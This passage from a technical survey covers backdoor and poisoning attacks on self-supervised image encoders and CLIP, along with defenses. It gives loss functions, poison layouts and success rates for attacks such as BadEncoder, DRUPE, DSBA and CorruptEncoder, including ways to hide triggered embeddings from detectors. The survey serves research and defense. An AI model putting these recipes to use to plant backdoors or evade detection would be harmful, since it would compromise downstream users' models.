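- **Size of the dataset.** With 300 poisons, the score stayed almost constant as the dataset grew from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. With 75, it fell once the dataset passed a million.

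The last finding matters most for an attack on the real CLIP, which trained on 400 million pairs. An attacker would need 40,000 poisons if success depended on poisoning 0.01% of the data, but only a few hundred if it depended on the number of poisons alone. Bansal and colleagues also found that dataset size had little effect, with 1,500 poisons giving success rates of 99.7%, 98.9% and 99.9% among 500,000, 1.5 million and 3 million pairs. But the decline with 75 poisons suggests that the required number grows slowly with the dataset, and 3 million pairs is less than 1% of CLIP's training data.

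### Is a caption a label?

Researchers disagree about whether an attack on CLIP counts as an attack on learning without labels. *BadEncoder* describes the training data as "unlabeled (image, text) pairs", since nobody has sorted the images into classes. Huang and colleagues call CLIP a self-supervised method. Carlini and Terzis hope that others will extend their analysis to self-supervised learning "more broadly", which implies that CLIP is one case of it.

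Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, treat captions as "natural language supervision", which many unlabeled datasets lack. Their example is CEM500K, a collection of 500,000 electron microscope images of cells. An attacker who tampers with a copy has no captions to rewrite and may not know enough biology to tell what an image shows.

Both descriptions are reasonable. The developer of CLIP avoided the cost of labeling, but an attacker can use a caption in nearly the same way as a label. Adding the trigger to an image of a dog and pairing it with a sentence about basketball is a dirty-label attack that uses a sentence instead of a class number, and Carlini and Terzis say the attack required no new technical ideas.

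In experiments, the attack worked better when the attacker wrote the captions. Bansal and colleagues put a trigger on 1,500 images whose captions already contained the word "banana". The success rate was 83.6%, compared with 99.9% when they put the trigger on random images and replaced the captions. Huang and colleagues got 95% from a similar attack with unchanged captions on a ResNet-50, but only 19% on a vision transformer. An attacker who doesn't change the captions needs images of the target class, as does the attacker in Saha and colleagues' work.

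Counting captions as a form of supervision therefore makes sense when comparing attackers. The low poisoning rates on CLIP are little guide to the rates needed against methods such as SimCLR or BYOL, where the attacker has no text to write. Whether captions count as supervision also affects which of the 2021 attacks counts as the first on self-supervised learning.

### Later attacks on CLIP

Some later attacks poison a finished model instead of its original training data. Bansal and colleagues took OpenAI's released CLIP and trained it further on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The backdoor worked on 94.6% of triggered images, and zero-shot accuracy on clean images fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%. *BadEncoder* also backdoored CLIP by editing its image encoder directly. *BadCLIP++* (2026) assumes a much more powerful attacker than one who posts captioned pictures and hopes a scraper collects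 them. Its attacker controls the whole training process and publishes the resulting model for others to download.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, put the trigger in the text. Their attacker wants any search query containing a certain word or sentence to return images of one class. To make the nonsense word "zx" return boats, they took 20 photographs of boats and paired each with five captions about other things, adding "zx" to every caption. The captions are unrelated to boats and to each other, so "zx" is the only text that predicts a boat. With the trigger in the text, the attacker now needs images of the target class.

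Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions and tested it on captions with the trigger added. A boat was the top result for 92.7% of queries with the trigger word and 98.7% with a trigger sentence, compared with 0.4% for a clean model. On YFCC, the figures were 70.6% and 79.1%.

Yao and colleagues also found a practical limit to Carlini and Terzis's method of collecting captions by keyword. Among a million image and caption pairs, more than half of the ImageNet classes had too few captions to supply even 30 poisons. Yao and colleagues therefore trained a network to write more, favoring captions whose background details suit the target class. In a targeted poisoning test on 24 images, the generated captions raised the success rate from 62.5% to 95.8%.

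### Repairing a poisoned model

CleanCLIP, a defense proposed by Bansal and colleagues, trains the poisoned model further on 100,000 clean pairs. Ordinary CLIP training on these pairs left the attack's success rate at 99.8%. Adding a second loss, which pulls together two versions of each image and, separately, two versions of each caption, cut it to 10.5% and lowered clean accuracy by one point. They reason that learning about images apart from text weakens the association between the trigger and the word. The extra loss helped little when they used it from the start on poisoned data, where the attack's success rate was still 90.7%.

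CleanCLIP is much less effective against BadCLIP, a 2024 attack that optimizes the trigger pattern in advance. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that CleanCLIP reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 17% for a plain patch, but only from 99% to 90% for BadCLIP.

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, remove the backdoor by arithmetic on the model's weights. They train the poisoned model a little further on 2,000 triggered images to strengthen the backdoor, and record how the weights change. Then they subtract a multiple of that change from the poisoned model's weights. For a patch backdoor tested on ImageNet, the attack's success rate fell from 93.6% to 2.0% and clean accuracy from 67.2% to 63.9%. This version requires the defender to know the trigger; otherwise they must first reconstruct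 a substitute trigger from the model.

### Finding the poisoned pairs

A defender who holds the training data can instead look for poisoned pairs before training the final model. One check is to measure how well each caption fits its image using the CLIPScore, the cosine similarity of their CLIP representations. However, the scores of clean and poisoned pairs overlap because many clean captions from the web also fit their images badly.

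Huang and colleagues ignore the captions and look at where the images lie. They first train a CLIP model on the suspect data and then compare images in random batches. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 1,024 rarely contains two triggered images. A triggered image therefore has only clean neighbors, and these are far away because the encoder places triggered images in a region of their own. One of their detectors expresses this as

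$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where $N_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbors of image $q$, and $d_k$ is the distance from an image to its $k$-th nearest neighbor. A score well above 1 means that the image is more isolated than its neighbors are. A refinement called DAO also adjusts for how the data spreads out locally.

Huang and colleagues found that, with a ResNet-50, DAO ranked a poisoned image as more suspicious than a clean one at least 97% of the time for every attack they tried. With the vision transformer, the figure ranged from 71% for unchanged captions to 98%. They suggest using a ResNet-50 to clean the data even if the final model is a transformer. Removing the most suspicious 10% of pairs and retraining brought most attacks below 1% success with little effect on clean accuracy. The search takes 15 minutes on four GPUs,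 but training the model it relies on takes about 100 GPU hours.

Huang and colleagues also found an apparent backdoor that nobody had planted. Conceptual Captions contains 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. They reconstructed cake-like triggers from their own model and from a public one trained on a larger collection. These triggers succeeded 92% and 99% of the time when pasted onto ImageNet photographs. An optimized pattern can sometimes fool a clean model too, so the success rates alone don't prove that the repeated pictures were the cause, but the triggers' resemblance to the cake supports that explanation.

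Chen and colleagues proposed a detector called CASCADE, which again checks the captions. It uses an image-captioning model to predict a text representation from each image and flags the pairs whose real caption differs most from the prediction. It then searches the uncertain pairs for captions similar to the flagged ones, since poisoned captions all mention the same target. The table shows the share of clean pairs that a defender would have to discard to catch every poisoned pair, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

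| Attack | CLIPScore | DAO | CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 34.1% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Unchanged captions | 40.3% | 18.9% | 11.5% |
| BadCLIP | 64.8% | 8.7% | 15.4% |
| Average of nine attacks | 45.8% | 7.9% | 5.8% |

CASCADE is better on average, but DAO does better against the visible patch and BadCLIP. Even 5.8% of Conceptual Captions is more than 170,000 clean pairs.

Chen and colleagues then tested an adaptive attacker, who optimized the trigger to make images resemble the target class and used newly written descriptions instead of template captions. The share of clean pairs lost rose to 11.4%. Most of their other tests use template captions, which closely resemble one another. Carlini and Terzis took varied captions from the dataset, so their original backdoor may be harder for CASCADE to find than the patch attack in the table.

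## Editing a finished encoder: BadEncoder (2021)

The attacks described so far poison training data that somebody else collects. *BadEncoder*, by Jinyuan Jia, Yupei Liu and Neil Gong, instead describes an attacker who briefly retrains a finished encoder and offers the result for download. The attack needs one image of the target class, and in their main experiments it worked on at least 95% of images containing the trigger.

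### The attacker and the victim

Jia and colleagues consider two attackers. One is an untrusted provider who pretrains and publishes a backdoored encoder. The other is a third party who downloads a clean encoder, adds a backdoor and republishes it, for instance on GitHub. In both cases, the victim uses the encoder to build a downstream classifier with their own clean labeled data. The attacker never sees that data and cannot interfere with the classifier's training. A victim who gets the encoder from a trustworthy source is safe from this attack.

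The attacker starts with three things:

- a clean pretrained encoder
- a set of unlabeled images, which Jia and colleagues call the shadow dataset
- one or more reference images of the target class, such as a photograph of a truck found on the web.

The attacker puts the trigger on every shadow image. These images can show anything, so they don't have to include trucks, and they need no labels. But the attacker does have to choose the target class in advance and expect somebody to build a classifier that includes it.

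The BadEncoder attacker has far more control over the model than the one Saha and colleagues describe, and needs one photograph of the target class instead of about 650.

The Latent Backdoor Attack (2019) also passes a backdoor from a pretrained model to the classifiers built on it, but it requires labeled images from the victim's task. Jia and colleagues adapted it to encoders and gave it half of the test images from the non-target classes. With the trigger added to the other half, it succeeded on at most 24% of them, compared with about 99% for BadEncoder.

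### The three loss terms

Let $f$ be the clean encoder, which stays fixed, and $f'$ the copy that the attacker edits. With one reference image $r$, a trigger $e$ and a shadow dataset $D$, the three terms in *BadEncoder* are

$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -\,s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

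where $x \oplus e$ is the image $x$ with the trigger on it and $s$ is cosine similarity. With several reference images, the first two terms average over them.

- $L_0$ plants the backdoor. It pulls the representation of every triggered image toward that of the reference image, so a dog with a white square comes to look like the truck photograph to the encoder.
- $L_1$ holds the reference image in place. Without it, the edited encoder could satisfy $L_0$ by moving the truck photograph and the triggered images together to some spot where the victim's classifier sees no truck.
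- $L_2$ keeps the encoder useful by tying its representation of each clean image to the original one.

The attacker minimizes $L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$ by gradient descent, with both weights set to 1 by default. Each term lies between −1 and 1. $L_1$ and $L_2$ start at or near their minimum because $f'$ starts as a copy of $f$, so the attacker has to lower $L_0$ without raising them much.

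Jia and colleagues removed each term in turn, using an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for STL-10, another ten-class set of everyday objects and animals. With the clean encoder, the classifier reached 76.1% accuracy.

| Term removed | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| $L_0$ (triggered images match the reference) | 76.5% | 9.5% |
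| $L_1$ (reference stays in place) | 75.9% | 59.2% |
| $L_2$ (clean images stay in place) | 50.1% | 9.1% |

The last row is less obvious than the others because $L_2$ was meant only to preserve accuracy. Without $L_2$, the encoder deteriorates so much that the downstream classifier misclassifies the reference image and puts the triggered images in the same wrong class.

### Results on six pairs of datasets

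For the main experiments, Jia and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 encoders with SimCLR and edited them for 200 passes over 50,000 unlabeled images. The trigger was a 10×10-pixel white square in the bottom right corner of a 32×32 image, covering about a tenth of the image. The downstream classifier was a small network with two hidden layers on top of the frozen encoder. They used the datasets CIFAR-10, STL-10, GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign) and SVHN (digits from house numbers).

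| Pretraining data | Downstream data | Success rate, clean encoder | Success rate, backdoored encoder | Accuracy on clean images, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 2.8% | 98.6% | 81.8% → 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 37.5% | 99.1% | 58.5% → 69.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 10.4% | 99.7% | 76.1% → 76.2% |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 1.7% | 95.0% | 76.1% → 76.6% |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 46.1% | 97.6% | 55.4% → 65.6% |
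| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 12.3% | 98.5% | 86.8% → 86.6% |

These success rates cover all triggered test images, including those that already show the target class, so a clean encoder scores about 10% on a ten-class set. Clean encoders score higher on SVHN because the target class was "one", the most common digit.

Clean accuracy stayed within one point on every dataset except SVHN, where it rose by about ten points. Jia and colleagues suspect that the additional training happens to produce better features for SVHN, whose images often include distracting neighboring digits.

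The shadow images hardly need to resemble the pretraining data. With 10,000 food photographs as the shadow dataset for an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded on 93% of traffic signs, 85% of house numbers and 98% of STL-10 images. A republisher who doesn't know what the encoder was trained on can therefore use whatever pictures are available.

One edit can also insert several backdoors. Jia and colleagues gave airplanes, horses and trucks each their own colored square as a trigger and one reference image, and all three triggers worked more than 99% of the time. When they targeted three downstream datasets at once, the success rates were 93%, 100% and 100%.

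### Google's encoder and CLIP

Jia and colleagues then edited two encoders that companies had published. The first was Google's SimCLR encoder, pretrained on ImageNet. They used 1% of ImageNet's training images as the shadow dataset and one reference image per target. The backdoor worked on 98.9% to 99.99% of triggered images, and clean accuracy did not fall on any of the three downstream datasets.

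The second encoder attacked was CLIP. Without access to CLIP's training data, BadEncoder used CIFAR-10 images as the shadow dataset. It edited only the image encoder. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against both classifiers trained on labeled images and zero-shot classifiers. It works on zero-shot classifiers because the edited encoder gives a triggered image nearly the same representation as a truck photograph, and that representation is already close to the one for the text "a photo of a truck". The attacker therefore needs no captions, unlike in Carlini and Terzis's backdoor attack.

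Only one of the three zero-shot classifiers built on CLIP was accurate enough to be worth attacking. Accuracy on STL-10 was 94.6% before the edit and 92.8% after, but it was only about 30% on traffic signs and 12% on house numbers. On house numbers, the clean model already assigned more than half of the triggered images to the target digit.

### Why the choice of reference image matters

Jia and colleagues collected three truck photographs from the web and ran the attack on STL-10 with each.

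| Reference image | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Truck 0 | 99.7% |
| Truck 1 | 11.6% |
| Truck 2 | 0.2% |
| All three together | 99.2% |

The downstream classifier correctly labeled the first photograph as a truck and misclassified the other two. The attacker only trains the encoder to represent triggered images like the reference photograph, so their label depends on how the victim's classifier later labels that photograph. If it labels the truck as a car, it also labels triggered images as cars.

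The 0.2% is far below the 10% that a clean encoder gives, so even real trucks were no longer classified as trucks once they carried the trigger. The backdoor evidently worked in that run too, but sent images to a class the attacker hadn't chosen.

The success rates in the main experiments therefore apply when the downstream classifier correctly classifies the attacker's reference photograph, which Jia and colleagues state as an assumption about their default reference image. A real attacker cannot check this on the victim's classifier, but can use several photographs at once. Jia and colleagues conclude from the truck test that one correctly classified photograph among them is enough, though they tried this with only one set of three.

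### DRUPE: hiding triggered images among clean ones

BadEncoder pulls all triggered images toward the same point in the encoder's output, which makes them easy to spot. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, measured an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between triggered images in one BadEncoder model and 0.27 between clean images. The triggered images also lay well outside the region that clean images occupy. Detectors for finished encoders look for these patterns.

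DRUPE keeps BadEncoder's threat model and patch trigger but changes where the encoder maps triggered images in feature space.

First, it moves the triggered images as a group into the region of the clean ones. The attacker minimizes

$$L_{\text{diff}} = \frac{d}{\sigma}$$

where $d$ is the sliced Wasserstein distance between the two groups and $\sigma$ is the spread of the clean group. To compute $d$, the attacker projects all the representations onto many random directions and measures how far apart the two groups lie along each. Dividing by $\sigma$ closes a loophole, because the encoder could otherwise reduce $d$ by squeezing the clean representations together, leaving the triggered images just as conspicuous relative to the rest.

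Second, DRUPE spreads out the embeddings of triggered images. The attacker takes three reference images and makes 50 cropped and recolored versions of each, to approximate the variety of the target class. Training moves each triggered image's embedding toward that of the nearest version, while a separate loss term pushes the triggered images' embeddings apart. Tao and colleagues say BadEncoder also uses three reference images, but its default is one.

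They compared the two attacks on nine pairs of pretraining and downstream datasets. The distance in the table is $d/\sigma$.

| Average over nine pairs | BadEncoder | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 81.3% | 80.5% |
| Similarity between triggered images | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Distance from clean images | 12.27 | 0.77 |

Clean images had an average similarity of 0.31 in the DRUPE encoders, so triggered images no longer stood out much. DECREE, a detector that tries to reconstruct a trigger from the encoder, flagged all ten BadEncoder models and none of the ten DRUPE models. DRUPE's attack success rate was about one percentage point lower than BadEncoder's.

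The choice of reference images still matters, but a bad choice lowered the success rate less than it did in the truck test. DRUPE succeeded 68% of the time with three images that were outliers in their class, compared with about 96% for images picked at random. The two tests are not quite comparable, because the classifier may still recognize an unusual photograph.

DRUPE is less reliable when the victim changes the encoder. Most experiments on edited encoders keep them frozen. When Tao and colleagues retrained the whole model on STL-10, the attack's success rate fell from 96.7% to 48.6%, and accuracy was slightly higher than with the frozen encoder. They argue that few users have the resources to retrain very large encoders. Distillation, the defense that Saha and colleagues proposed, also helps against edited encoders. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*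 (2024) reports that it lowered the attack's success rate from 80.9% to 27.5%, with a 6.35% loss of accuracy.

### An invisible trigger (2025)

People can easily notice a white square. Attackers on supervised classifiers have long used subtler triggers, such as a slight warp or a photo filter, but these work poorly on self-supervised encoders. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested four such triggers in BadEncoder in place of the square. Average success rates over six dataset pairs ranged from 11% to 29%.

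Contrastive pretraining uses augmentations to teach an encoder to ignore shifts in color and similar changes, so the encoder also tends to ignore a trigger that resembles them. This has been proved for an ideal encoder, one that gives every augmented version of an image the same representation. If the trigger is itself one of the augmentations, the triggered image has the same representation as the image's other augmented versions, and no classifier built on the encoder can tell them apart.

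The proof does not cover the triggers the paper tested, because SimCLR's augmentations do not include warping and an encoder may no longer be ideal after an attacker edits its weights. For real encoders, the paper relies on an experiment in which a SimCLR encoder could hardly distinguish warped images from augmented ones. The success rates also vary more than the explanation would suggest. One of the four triggers reached 98% on traffic signs with an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 but 8% with one pretrained on STL-10.

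Their own attack, INACTIVE, learns a trigger that differs from the augmentations. A second network, the injector, takes an image and returns a slightly altered copy. The attacker trains it to minimize

$$L = L_{\text{stealthy}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{disentangle}} + \beta\, L_{\text{alignment}}$$

The first term keeps the altered copy close to the original on several measures of image similarity. The second pushes the altered copy's hue, saturation and brightness away from those of an augmented copy. The third is BadEncoder's $L_0$. The attacker alternates between training the injector and using BadEncoder's three terms to edit the encoder.

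This attacker must also know which augmentations the encoder's maker used. A provider who trained the encoder already knows them, but a republisher has to rely on what the maker has disclosed.

Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 99.1% on the six pairs. Their triggered images scored 0.96 for structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical structure, compared with 0.84 for images with BadEncoder's white square. Average clean accuracy was unchanged, but gains on SVHN offset losses of 2.1 points on STL-10 and 2.7 points on GTSRB with the CIFAR-10 encoder. The attack's success rate averaged 98.7% on Google's ImageNet encoder.

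The attack also works across pretraining methods. The supplement to *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* reports an average attack success rate of 99.6% for encoders pretrained with MoCo, SimSiam, BYOL and SwAV. The lowest rate for SwAV was 96.9%, so clustering-based pretraining does not protect against an attacker who can edit the weights. The supplement lists no clean-encoder accuracy for these runs, so it is unclear how much the edit reduced accuracy. In one run, a SimSiam encoder with a traffic-sign classifier, the backdoored model classified only 29% of clean images correctly.

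### DSBA: a trigger for every image (2026)

*GhostEncoder* (2023) hides a different trigger in each image and had a success rate of 96.6% in one comparison. *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) also uses such triggers and, like DRUPE, aims to keep the embeddings of triggered images among those of clean ones.

In the first half of training, the attacker freezes the encoder and trains a generator that produces a faint pattern for each image. The pattern typically changes no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. In the second half, the attacker alternates between training the generator and training the encoder. The generator learns which small changes move each image toward the target, and the encoder learns to respond to them. An additional loss matches the mean and variance of the triggered images' representations to those of clean images.

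The target is the average representation of three to five reference images, computed with the clean encoder. Because this target is fixed, DSBA does not need a term like BadEncoder's $L_1$ to stop it from drifting. Wang and colleagues write that their attacker knows nothing of the downstream tasks. But the attacker chooses the reference images for a particular task and class, so they must at least guess what someone will want to classify.

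DSBA succeeded on 93.1% to 99.7% of triggered images across nine dataset pairs, averaging 96.0%. Clean accuracy stayed within three points. The triggered images had a structural similarity score of 0.99. The attack took about ten hours on one GPU, twice as long as BadEncoder.

All four attacks report results on the same six pairs of small datasets, with SimCLR encoders.

| Attack | Average success rate | Lowest of the six |
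|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| DRUPE | 96.9% | 96.1% |
| INACTIVE | 99.1% | 98.0% |
| DSBA | 96.1% | 93.1% |

BadEncoder's success rate left little room for improvement, so the later attacks improve on it mainly by hiding the trigger better. Wang and colleagues still claim a much higher success rate for DSBA than for earlier hidden triggers. For comparison, they ran the attack from *Towards Imperceptible Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (2024), an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, and it averaged only 80% on these six pairs. DSBA's success rate is slightly lower than the one Zhang and colleagues published for their attack. Changes between the two versions of the paper may explain part of the gap between the published figures and the rerun, or the rerun may not have reproduced the attack well.

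Wang and colleagues also removed DSBA's losses one at a time. Without the loss that trains the encoder to match triggered images to the target and to preserve clean ones, the attack still succeeded 51% of the time. The generator probably finds patterns that push images toward the target class even when the encoder hasn't been trained to respond to them. Part of DSBA's success may therefore come from the trigger alone rather than a backdoor in the encoder.

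## Poisons built from a few reference images: PoisonedEncoder, CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment

BadEncoder can work from a single photograph of the target class because its attacker trains the encoder directly. An attacker who can only add images to the training data lacks that control, but can partly make up for it by exploiting random cropping. Contrastive learning trains the encoder to produce similar features for two random crops of the same image, and in an ordinary photograph both crops show parts of one scene. If the attacker submits an image with a cat on the left and a truck on the right, some pairs will have part of the cat in one crop and part of the truck in the other, and training will make their features more similar too.

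PoisonedEncoder, CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment all rely on this, unlike the attack by Saha and colleagues, which needs the patch in both copies.

### PoisonedEncoder: one chosen picture

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) describes an attacker who wants a downstream classifier to misclassify one particular picture, for example by labelling a photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attacker collects reference images of speed limit signs. To make each poisoned image, they pick one at random and join it to the left, right, top or bottom of the stop sign photograph.

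Formally, the attacker wants the set of poisons $P$ that solves

$$\max_{P}\ \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} s\big(f_P(t),\, f_P(r)\big)$$

where $t$ is the chosen picture, $R$ the set of reference images, $s$ cosine similarity, and $f_P$ the encoder that results from training on the clean data plus $P$. Solving this directly would mean calculating how each change to a poison alters the trained encoder, and the attacker knows neither the victim's data nor the loss. Joining the pictures avoids the calculation, because the victim's own training then raises the similarity. In one test, the average similarity between the chosen picture and the reference images was 0.18 with a clean encoder and 0.69 with a poisoned one.

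In the main experiments, the attacker had 50 reference images and poisoned 1% of the training set. Liu and colleagues ran each setting ten times, using a different picture each time. With encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in eight runs on STL-10, nine on a classifier that checks whether a person is wearing a face mask, and five on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. With encoders pretrained on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 small photographs, the counts were seven, ten and four, in the same order. Clean accuracy barely changed in most cases.

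On STL-10 with the CIFAR-10 encoder, the attack worked in eight runs out of ten when it used all four arrangements, compared with four to six when it used only one. The attack also depends on how well the downstream classifier recognizes the target class. It worked every time for most STL-10 target classes but in only one of nine runs for "dog", and the classifier recognized just half of ordinary dog pictures. BadEncoder's truck photographs failed for a similar reason.

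### Why PoisonedEncoder is not a backdoor

PoisonedEncoder is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor, because it has no trigger and is meant to affect only the chosen picture. Liu and colleagues draw the same distinction.

Later papers often list it among backdoor attacks anyway. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) puts it under backdoor attacks on visual encoders. *DIFT* (2026), a defense paper by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, puts it under "Data Poisoning Backdoor Attacks" while describing poisons that contain no trigger.

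The confusion may come partly from a short section near the end of *PoisonedEncoder*, which extends the method to a real backdoor. The attacker pastes a 10×10 patch onto random pictures from other classes and joins each to a reference image of the target class. With 50 reference images of airplanes, 500 other pictures and 1% poisoning of CIFAR-10, the STL-10 classifier labeled 96.5% of triggered images "airplane". Because the name covers two attacks, a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

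### CorruptEncoder: an object, a trigger and a background

*Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, by Zhang and colleagues, proposes CorruptEncoder, an attack in which the attacker has as few as three reference images. Because the same three pictures appear in hundreds of poisoned images, the encoder may associate the trigger with the background, such as the grass or wall behind a dog, instead of with the dog.

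The attacker therefore builds each poison as follows.

1. Cut the object, such as the dog, out of a reference image. Zhang and colleagues traced the outlines by hand.
2. Pick an unrelated background photograph and scale or crop it to the right size.
3. Paste the object at one edge of the background and the trigger, a square of random pixels, in the remaining space.

The aim is for one crop to show only the dog and the other only the trigger with some background. Zhang and colleagues express the chance of this as

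$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

where $s$ is the side of a square crop and $S$ the largest side that fits into the image. $p_1$ is the chance that the first crop lies wholly within the object, and $p_2$ the chance that the second contains the whole trigger and no part of the object.

For example, a background 200 pixels wide and 100 high might have an object 100 pixels square at its left end and a 40-pixel trigger in the middle of its right half. Both crops are 70 pixels square.

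- The top left corner of a crop can move across 200 − 70 = 130 pixels and down 100 − 70 = 30, an area of 3,900.
- The crop lies within the object if its corner stays in the first 30 pixels across. That area is 30 × 30 = 900, so $p_1$ = 900/3,900, or about 23%.
- The crop contains the trigger and avoids the object if its corner lies between 100 and 130 pixels across. That area is also 900, so $p_2$ is also 23%.
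- The chance of both is 0.23 × 0.23, or about 5.3%.

If the background were 300 pixels wide, with the trigger again in the middle of the free space, the chance would fall to 1.7%, because more crops would miss both the object and the trigger. If the background were 150 pixels wide, the chance would be zero, because a 70-pixel crop would not fit beside the object.

Averaged over all crop sizes, the 200-pixel layout gives a suitable pair of crops about 1.1% of the time, or 2.2% if either crop may be the one with the trigger. Zhang and colleagues trained for 200 passes over the data, so at the 2.2% rate each poisoned image would supply a suitable pair about four times, and 650 such images would supply about 2,800. These figures are rough because real crops also vary in shape.

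Zhang and colleagues proved that the object should be at the edge and the trigger in the center of the free space, and that the background should be no higher than the object when the object and trigger sit side by side. They found numerically that the best background width is about twice the object's, and the success rate in their experiments also peaked at that width. To make the poisons less uniform, they usually placed the trigger at random near the best spot instead of exactly on it.

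### Results with three reference images

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 650 images, or 0.5% of a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and pretrained with MoCo v2. They compared CorruptEncoder with the backdoor version of PoisonedEncoder, limiting both to three reference images, and with the attack by Saha and colleagues, which used 650 reference images, including duplicates where a class had too few.

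| Downstream dataset | Saha and colleagues | PoisonedEncoder | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 100 classes | 5.5% | 76.7% | 96.2% |
| 100 other ImageNet classes | 14.3% | 53.2% | 89.9% |
| Pets | 4.6% | 45.8% | 72.1% |
| Flowers | 1.0% | 44.4% | 89.0% |

PoisonedEncoder's attack success rate varied with the target class, from 61% for Komondors to 7% for Rottweilers. CorruptEncoder reached 91% for Rottweilers. Zhang and colleagues attribute PoisonedEncoder's weaker results to repeated backgrounds in the reference images. CorruptEncoder cuts out the object to avoid this problem.

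CorruptEncoder still fails if the classifier doesn't recognize the reference objects. The CorruptEncoder+ variant adds five more images of the target class. In 130 of the 650 poisons, the attacker joins a reference image to one of these extra images, which moves the reference image's representation closer to the rest of its class. This raised the success rate on Pets from 72.1% to 93.6%. The reference images for both versions came from the test set of the downstream dataset, and a real attacker would probably have to settle for pictures less similar to the downstream data.

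Zhang and colleagues also adapted CorruptEncoder to CLIP, poisoning 500 of 500,000 image-caption pairs. Half of the poisons pair a triggered image with a caption naming the target class, as Carlini and Terzis did. The other half pair the same kind of caption with a picture of the real object. These help when the class is rare in the training data, since the model may otherwise never learn to associate the class name with images of the object. When the target class was "lorikeet", Carlini and Terzis's attack had a success rate of 0.1%, compared with 89% for CorruptEncoder. For "street sign", both exceeded 90%.

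### Noisy Alignment: imitating a model editing attack

Chen and colleagues proposed Noisy Alignment in 2025 to address the gap between data poisoning and model editing attacks. BadEncoder, a model editing attack, trains the encoder to represent any image with the trigger like a reference image. Chen and colleagues argue that this training has two effects and that earlier poisoning attacks achieve only the first.

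Let $u$ be the representation of a reference image, scaled to length 1, and $v$ that of a panda with the trigger on it. Split $v$ into a part of length $\alpha$ along $u$ and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to it. The cosine similarity of the two is then

$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2}}$$

Training can raise the similarity by increasing $\alpha$, which moves the panda toward the target class, or by shrinking $v_\perp$, which removes remaining information about the panda. With $\alpha$ = 0.6 and a $v_\perp$ of length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Cutting that length to 0.2 raises the similarity to 0.95. Chen and colleagues call shrinking $v_\perp$ "noise compression", and suggest that attacks often fail because the panda influences the embedding more than the trigger does.

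To get this effect from data alone, the attacker places an arbitrary photograph carrying the trigger next to a whole reference image. Chen and colleagues then treat the layout as an optimization problem. The variables are the positions of the two pictures and the trigger and the size of the canvas, and the quantity to maximize is

$$\frac{1}{S-e}\int_e^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,p_3(s)\,ds$$

where $e$ is the side of the trigger. Here $p_1$ is the chance that one crop contains the trigger and stays inside the triggered photograph, $p_2$ the chance that the other stays inside the reference image, and $p_3$ the chance that the crops do not overlap. (The last condition holds automatically when the first two do, provided the pictures themselves don't overlap.) In the solution, the two pictures are the same size and touch, the canvas is exactly large enough for both, and the trigger sits in the center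 of its photograph.

With pictures 100 pixels square and a 40-pixel trigger, this layout matches the worked example above and gives the same 5.3% chance. So the geometry gives Noisy Alignment no advantage over CorruptEncoder. CorruptEncoder may also have noise compression, since its trigger also sits on an unrelated photograph. The closest precedent is the backdoor version of PoisonedEncoder, which also joins a triggered picture to a reference image. Chen and colleagues left that attack out of their comparison.

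### How Noisy Alignment compares with earlier attacks

Chen and colleagues poisoned about 650 ImageNet-100 images, or 0.5% of the dataset. The table gives attack success rates. SimSiam, like BYOL, is a contrastive method without negatives. The BLTO attack trains a network to generate the trigger.

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
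| CorruptEncoder+ | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| BLTO | 45.1% | 77.6% | 31.6% | 51.0% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |

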